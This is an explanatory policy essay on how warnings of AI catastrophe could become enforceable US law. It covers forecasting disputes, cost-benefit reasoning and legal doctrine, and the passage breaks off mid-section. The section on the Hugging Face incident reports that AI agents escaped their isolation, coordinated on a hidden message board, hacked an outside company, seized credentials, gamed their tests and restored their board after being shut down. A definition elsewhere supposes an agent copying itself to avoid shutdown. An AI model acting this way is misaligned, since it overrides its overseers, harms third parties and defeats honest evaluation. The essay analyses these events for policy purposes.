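# Turning warnings of AI catastrophe into enforceable policy

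## What the warnings say and what a rule needs

Since 2023, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and the heads of companies that build it have publicly warned that advanced systems could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Some of them have asked governments for binding rules. These warnings give legislatures a reason to act but little of the detail a law needs. Lawmakers have to decide whether the danger justifies action, describe how the harm would come about, estimate its size, write a statutory definition, choose a test of compliance and settle who is liable. They also have to decide what powers a regulator should have over dangers that nobody has yet described.

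People disagree about most of those steps. Some critics think the warnings are too speculative to base a law on, while some people who issue them see the demand for specifics as a reason for delay. The practical question behind these disagreements is how specific a warning has to become before an official can enforce it, and how much of the original worry remains once it is that specific.

### The warnings of September 2026

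On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the ...". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

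Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI that surpasses the most intelligent humans and helps build its own successors. The extracts in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* also include two remedies. He thought that agreements among US companies on the pace of development had become more viable, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

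Part of his evidence was his account of what colleagues tell him in private. He also said in an interview, which Mint summarised, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what the pressure to win would do later. He left after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he had little to gain from talking up the company's value, though that doesn't show he is right.

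Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He added that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. His period runs to 2036, several years past Coxon's. People dispute whether a personal estimate like this counts as evidence for a government.

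Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He pointed to an attack in July by a large group of OpenAI's AI agents on another company. He worried that within six to twelve months, if nobody built the necessary guardrails, such a group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him that weekend. Amodei described what would do the harm, roughly when, by what capability and at what cost, which is more than Coxon or Hubinger offered.

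President Donald Trump answered on Monday 14 September by calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* notes that he had some support from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has described the risks as overblown. Trump had earlier spoken in favour of "kill switches" for shutting down AI systems, so his dismissal of the takeover story did not mean he opposed every safeguard.

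Congress reacted faster than it usually does to statements by AI researchers. Within days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for action. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, lists proposals for kill switches, a special session of Congress, urgent talks with China and a new federal agency modelled on those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Bernie Sanders and others wanted to ban superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the July attack.

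Solender (2026) wrote in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that lawmakers were at the "concepts of a plan" stage. He also reported that a senior House Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Two other opponents, Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI, some of which have ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision was his own. Even if he did coordinate with them, that would bear on the timing of the warning but hardly on whether it is true.

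### From one sentence in 2023 to a list of blanks

The best-known earlier warning was a single sentence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said at the time that the statement was kept short because a long list of interventions would have diluted the message.

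The same brevity drew an objection. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote soon afterwards that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and he found the arguments for one vague. On this view, anyone who claims that AI could end humanity should explain how. Ng and others wanted to see a mechanism, but the signatories had only had to agree on a priority.

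The warnings of 2026 go some way to meeting that complaint, since they come with dates, companies and at least a sketch of a mechanism. They are still a long way from law. Suppose a legislator tried to enact Coxon's temporary ban on improving model capabilities as he put it. She would have to settle six things:

- The harm the rule exists to prevent. Coxon is clear that he means human extinction, but no court will ever hear a case about that after the fact, so the drafter needs some earlier or smaller event to stand in for it.
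- The regulated party. Coxon criticises OpenAI and Anthropic. The drafter must decide about Google, about a university laboratory, and about a small firm that adapts a model someone else has published.
- The required or forbidden conduct. "Improving capabilities" could mean a large new training run. It could also mean a software update that lets an old model work longer without help.
- The trigger, which is the fact that brings the duty into force. A temporary ban needs a second one, to end it.
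- The evidence. An inspector has to know which records or test results to ask for, and what in them would show a breach.
- The consequence of breach, such as a fine, an order to shut a system down, damages or a criminal penalty.

A resignation statement is meant to get people's attention, so it is hard to fault it for these gaps. The same six questions are a fairer test of what politicians proposed in reply, and some proposals do better than others. Creating a select committee on AI, as several Democrats wanted, would settle none of the questions and would only provide a place to discuss them.

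Senator Amy Klobuchar said that her bill should make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. That specifies who must act and what they must do, but not which test result would stop a release. Senate negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That provision would establish who may demand evidence, but officials or courts would later have to decide what "reasonable" means.

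Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is further along. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. That is specific enough for a company's lawyer to start work on. But the order would come after the incident had begun, and Coxon fears systems that people can no longer stop.

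### Terms that separate one danger from another

Much of the argument in Washington used "AI risk" to cover several different dangers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. An AI system that took over the world's governments and could never be removed would qualify even if nobody died. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm above some stated severity. Several US texts set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an AI-assisted attack on a water supply that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe, though it would be nowhere near an extinction.

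Misuse is harm that a person causes with the help of an AI system, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot to help him make a nerve agent. Loss of control is a situation in which a system acts against the intent of its developer or user and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, an agent told to shut down might copy itself to another computer and keep running. In September, the sponsors of the Senate bill described it as a response to nuclear or biological threats enabled by AI, which are mostly threats of misuse. Coxon and Hubinger were warning mainly about loss of control, so lawmakers could cite them in support of a statute confined to weapons and still not address their primary concern.

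A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Statutes usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps and with which AI capability, and where someone could interrupt those steps. For example, a threat model might describe a person without training who asks a model how to make a dangerous virus, orders the genetic material from a supplier, and grows the virus at home. The developer could block the first step and the supplier could block the second. Ng was in effect asking the 2023 signatories for a threat model.

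### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the force of the September warnings came from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products, and it intended the agents (instances of a model that carry out computer tasks on their own) to work in isolation from one another. The agents found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

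About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took limited private data and obtained credentials. It adds that they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters but did not affect its customer data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, and it said so publicly the next day.

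OpenAI concluded that the agents had been trying to cheat on their tests, that they rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and that they took on goals from one another. It called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions that no human directed. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

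Three outside researchers checked part of this during a total of six days at OpenAI. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents worked out a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Ajeya Cotra had expected a few separate escapes. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she admits how wrong she was about the scale and calls the event a major warning shot.

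The review is limited as evidence because OpenAI requested it and confined it to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends mostly on the company for information about the earlier weeks, when the behaviour first appeared. A less alarming reading of the incident is that the tests were badly designed. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress thought the most notable detail was that researchers had set the models roughly 200 impossible tasks. OpenAI's figures partly support him, since 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Bad test design may explain why the agents looked for a way out, but not why OpenAI took so long to notice that they had found one.

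In the terms above, this was a temporary loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intent and restored their message board after the company rebuilt the affected system, though OpenAI eventually stopped them. It was not misuse, because no person directed the attack. Nothing in OpenAI's account comes close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, so a duty that begins when a company offers a model to the public would not have applied to that model.

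### The position in December 2026

The United States still has no federal statute on catastrophic AI risk. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September there was almost no chance of passing one before the November elections. The company heads seemed to agree with one another by then, but members of Congress did not, and some supporters of regulation also criticized the bill under discussion in the Senate. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried the talks would let the industry police itself. At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement on the text, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

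The federal government has a voluntary accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It deals largely with measures such as internal and external auditors. States have gone further. On 9 September, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products.

The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills. The lawmakers who wrote the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, may split over a rewrite. Cruz said in November that he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

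AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and kill switches among the leading proposals. It also reports no clear consensus on which of them could make it into a final bill, or on whether federal law should override state laws. Trump, who has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which the Democrats do not have on their own.

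## Whether governments may act on a danger nobody can quantify

Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but he gave no calculation that others could check. If his estimate is roughly right, AI belongs near the top of every government's agenda. If it only reflects how worried he is, a legislator can fairly ask why it should outweigh the view of Jensen Huang, who thinks the risks are overblown.

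### The demand for a justification

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should set aside estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that an official who limits what people may build or release owes them a reason, unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race. If the official relies on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply that reason. They base this on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs "that reasonable people can reject". The greater a policy's burdens, and the more unevenly they fall, the better the explanation has to be. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and researchers who would lose by it could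 ask why they should bear the burden of protection against a speculative danger.

A forecaster could convince a sceptic of a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a theory or, failing both, by asking people to trust her judgement because her earlier forecasts turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that she can do none of these for human extinction by AI.

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The choice of class might shift the estimate by 20% or so, which is still good enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to classify. A country leaving the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from a treaty. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents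 that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

Theory helps estimate the risk from asteroids because they follow known physics. For AI, researchers have tried to estimate how much computation a human-level system needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption shaky. Even if it were correct, researchers could not use it to determine whether people could control the system.

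That leaves the forecaster's record. Here their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies prediction, had AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record on shorter-term questions) spend months trying to persuade one another. The participants then gave their probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

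| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, and a high estimate from the first group is at least a hundred times a low one from the second. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the written reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

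### Whether a track record could settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to show why a good forecasting record can't establish whom to believe. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the real chance is one in a million. The calculation gives the number of forecasts needed before the first has a 95% chance of the better score.

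An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart with the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses the squared error. The forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and there by very little. If the second forecaster's floor is ε, the average gap between their scores is of order ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that (the variance is about 0.1), and detecting a gap of size d through that noise takes on the order of 1/d² forecasts. That is 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or 10⁸ and 10¹² when ε is 0.01.

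The numbers are so large partly because the example mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones. An evaluator who asked only about rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster kept giving a 1% chance to events whose true chance was one in a million, about 300 questions would reveal the exaggeration, because if the true chance were 1%, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the 300 events happened. Evaluators can therefore detect the exaggeration in fields with plenty of rare events, such as insurance. Nobody can test a forecast of AI extinction this way because there aren't 300 similar events to ask about. This is the reference-class problem again, and the argument depends on it much more than on the scoring calculation.

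Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages higher estimates, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible underestimates, arguing that only high estimates are being used to justify restrictions.

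The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks the tournament's short-term predictions on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, so their records give no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. That counts a little against the suspicion of exaggeration, though someone can underestimate AI's future abilities and still overestimate the chance that it kills everyone.

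### Replies from law and from forecasters

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, objects in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that the principle about reasonable people, taken seriously, would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks, and courts have sometimes allowed agencies to regulate dangers they could not prove. Tokson concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater than in those cases.

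He is right about the strict form of the principle. Philosophers usually apply it to religious and moral doctrines, and it fits factual predictions poorly because reasonable people disagree about those all the time. His criticism doesn't rule out a milder version, in which heavier restrictions should have better public reasons behind them. Most regulators would accept that version, and it allows light measures when the evidence is weak.

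Tokson also rejects the claim that human extinction caused by AI would be unprecedented. He splits it into three steps: someone develops AI more capable than humans, the AI fails to share human goals, and the less capable species dies out. Each step has some precedent. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, one system told to sort data deleted it instead, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them to get the overall risk.

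This shows where people disagree, but it does not bring their answers much closer. Suppose one careful person gives each of three steps a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and another gives each 80%. The first arrives at 0.1% and the second at 51%. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the tournament, half of the AI experts gave 3% or less, though they were answering a different question, with a fixed date.

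Defenders of forecasting argue that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, but in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently. Officials can also learn from a change in a forecast when its level is doubtful. On the prediction site Metaculus, the forecasters' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Because wars have precedents, this example doesn't answer the objection about extinction, but it does show that a forecast can be useful to a government before anyone can fully explain it.

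The defenders' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast about the same unprecedented event when they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay made this objection and added that if uncertainty is so deep, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. These figures do not update the 3% from 2022 because the question was not about extinction.

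The same survey asked about the probability of a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about such an event, whereas in 2022 they had been far less worried than the experts about extinction. These forecasts are still judgements, but a legislator who wanted to act on them would find much firmer agreement about an event of this size than about extinction. The resulting law would address the smaller event rather than the extinction Coxon warned about.

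### Choosing by the worst case

Tokson proposes that officials decide without a precise probability. Under a rule called maximin, an official chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose restricting AI would cost $100 billion and prevent a catastrophe, while leaving it unrestricted would cost nothing if AI proves harmless but kill millions of people if it doesn't. An official following maximin would choose the restriction whatever the odds of catastrophe, because losing $100 billion is less bad than millions of deaths.

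Tokson applies the rule only to a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. This brings back part of the original problem, because someone still has to judge probabilities well enough to say that AI extinction is more likely than an alien invasion. That judgement can be much rougher than a choice between 0.38% and 3%.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, thinks maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators. By looking only at worst cases, they can give up large benefits to avoid remote harms. When the worst case is likely enough or bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends preventing it, so maximin adds nothing. Sunstein thinks maximin can be useful where officials cannot assign probabilities, or where extreme outcomes are more likely than a normal bell curve would suggest. Even then, he sees difficulty if removing the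 danger would be very expensive or would eliminate the chance of very large gains. A technology that might cause a disaster might also cure diseases, and a regulator who considers only the disaster ignores that possible benefit.

For AI, the most awkward question is whether a restriction could itself lead to catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that confining powerful AI to a few companies would weaken society's defences, so that one leaked model or one failed safeguard could do great damage. If they are right, both restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted could end in catastrophe, and maximin does not clearly favour either. Tokson's proposal works best for rules that impose little burden and are unlikely to make things worse. He cites California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, as a small step of the kind he wants. Governor Gavin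 Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

### A break-even calculation

Regulators who can't estimate the probability of a harm sometimes ask how likely it would have to be for a rule to pay for itself. This break-even probability is the cost of the rule divided by the product of the damage and the share of the risk that the rule removes. Suppose an AI accident would do $1 trillion in damage, and a $2 billion rule would cut the chance of it by a fifth. A fifth of $1 trillion is $200 billion, so the rule pays for itself if the probability of the accident is above $2 billion divided by $200 billion, or 1%.

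The tournament medians are for extinction, not a trillion-dollar accident, but using them as stand-ins shows how much the disagreement affects the decision. At the AI experts' 3%, the rule is worth $6 billion and passes easily. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is worth $760 million and fails. It also fails at the estimates of a quarter of the AI experts, who gave 0.25% or less. An official could therefore defend either decision as following the evidence.

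The break-even probability is much lower when the harm is extinction. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million in cost-benefit analysis. At that price, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a fifth of that is $16 quadrillion. The same $2 billion rule breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 8 million. Experts and superforecasters would approve it, and so would someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a million.

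They would also have to approve nearly anything else. If the risk is 0.38%, a rule that cut it by a fifth would be worth about $60 trillion, roughly half of what the world economy produces in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They note that some people also count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss even larger.

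With stakes this high, the main doubt shifts from the probability of extinction to the fifth number, how much the rule would change that probability. A second reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that policymakers need to know this and can't learn it from an estimate of doom alone. Nobody knows for certain even whether the rule would raise or lower the risk. If it raised the chance of extinction by one in ten million, the same method would count $8 billion in harm, four times the rule's cost. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to cost-benefit analysis of AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that the consequences of each choice are uncertain in direction as well as size.

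### Policies that need no agreed number

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that governments should reject restrictions on AI development but still adopt policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". They also accepted forecasts of nearer and clearer outcomes, such as economic effects, as a guide to policy.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call on governments to fund research on AI risks, hire more technical staff and build early-warning systems. Developers of high-stakes systems would have to be transparent about them and report harmful incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They call these "no regret" policies because such measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. More cautiously, they favour open models and wider access to AI for defenders, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They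 reject licences for building powerful AI and bans on open models.

Their position in 2026 is more graded. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the burden of proof is higher for a measure that restricts an activity before harm has occurred, falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. It regards US export controls on chips as modest, and government evaluation of models before release as fairly low on the scale.

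Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act looks quite ordinary by this measure, since Congress would pass it in the usual way and its shutdown power would apply only after a catastrophic incident. Coxon's temporary ban on improving capabilities would need much stronger reasons, because it would come before any catastrophe and stop a great deal of harmless work. The Hugging Face incident in July also weakens one of their objections to rules on how a company contains its agents. That objection concerned companies whose tools other people misuse, but OpenAI's own agents carried out the July attack during an OpenAI test, so a containment rule would fall on the party responsible.

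"No regret" policies are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, so they are likely to be fairly cheap and may be far too weak if the risk is high. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, responds that governments should start building the capacity to oversee such AI before they know what it can do. It argues that this will take years and that the AI may arrive within ten. This is a reason to hire inspectors now, but it doesn't establish when to close a laboratory.

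### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

A related argument in 2025 concerned who should bear the consequences of ignorance. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and sixteen co-authors had called for AI policy based on science. They wrote that evidence of the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard. They also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Newsom had used similar language about evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

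*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. Their lawyers advise them not to write down dangers that an opponent could cite in court. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory. A good record so far also proves little about rare failures, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart. The paper also notes that tobacco and fossil fuel companies asked for more research to delay regulation.

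Their solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for instance by banning the release of a certain model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models or write risk assessments. In their view, uncertainty about the danger can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require reporting at once. They list fifteen process measures, including independent assessments, documented shutdown procedures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the United States had only one of the fifteen fully in place, a government institute that studies AI risks.

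Casper and colleagues also attacked the 2024 article's independence, saying that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The criticism of disclosure is fair, but the argument about evidence has to be judged separately.

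The two sides are closer than the quarrel suggests. Bommasani's group set a high standard for highly committal policy, and a duty to file reports hardly qualifies as that. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are as sceptical as anyone of extinction forecasts, also recommend "evidence-seeking policies", several of which appear on the list of fifteen. The two sides still disagree over what should happen once the reports arrive. Casper and colleagues say only that any further regulation should depend on what people learn from them. The events at OpenAI show why the response matters, since one of its teams saw the agents' message board in late May and the company still failed to prevent the July attack. A reporting duty would have put such observations in front of an official, but someone would still have had to decide that they were alarming enough to act on.

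### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The objection to acting on unquantified risks does not apply to harms AI already causes. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, noted that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. Some critics argue that warnings of extinction make such laws less likely by drawing attention away from people AI is hurting now.

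In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out a catastrophe.

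Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep differences in tone from affecting the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

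The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, without a matching fall in concern about immediate harms. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, concern about immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points on the same scale. The only result that favours the critics came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it. Across all the groups in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more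 likely to do so.

For individual readers, the distraction claim has little support. Seeing a few headlines in a survey is much weaker exposure than seeing a post that drew more than 125 million views, but the result shows that people can worry about both at once. Congress's attention is more limited, because a committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction of individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Testing that would require comparing what legislatures and agencies worked on before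 and after warnings like those of September 2026.

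## What a law must specify to be enforceable

Wording that is specific enough for one official may be too vague for another to use. For example, a report of AI agents using an unauthorised message board could reach officials with different legal powers. A member of Congress can vote for a ban because the report worries her, but an agency that orders the same ban has to defend it in court with evidence. A prosecutor needs a law clear enough for the defendant to have known that the conduct was a crime, and an auditor needs a test that produces a result.

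### How little a legislature has to prove

Congress does not need evidence to regulate most business activity. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A company challenging such a law must rule out every conceivable reason for it, which companies almost never manage. Coxon's temporary ban on improving AI capabilities would therefore probably survive a claim that nobody had proved the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about justifying restrictions concerns how legislators should behave, and US courts do not enforce it against ordinary economic laws.

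The main exception is speech. When a law limits what people may publish, judges usually want the government to show that the harm is real. The Supreme Court has not decided whether publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts as speech. A ban on releasing open models is therefore probably easier to challenge than a limit on training models in private.

### Fair notice in criminal law

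Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a criminal statute is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this standard less strictly to civil rules for businesses, which can take legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means. They also apply it less strictly when the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew what he was doing.

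In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed longer sentences on people with several earlier convictions for violent felonies. That part counted any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury" as a violent felony. Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, guess how dangerous it was, and decide without further guidance how much danger was too much. The Court added that it did not generally doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

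A legislature can make it a crime to create a risk, as many states do with reckless endangerment. A jury can decide whether a man who fired a gun into a crowded street created a substantial risk, because jurors know what bullets do. They don't have similar knowledge of AI training runs, and the experts who might advise them disagree widely about the danger. One could infer from *Johnson* that this disagreement might make an AI offence void for vagueness, but no court has ruled on such an offence.

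### The Benzene decision and "significant risk"

Agencies have less freedom than Congress because they may use only the powers Congress gave them and must support their decisions with a record of evidence. The best-known case on how much evidence they need is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision.

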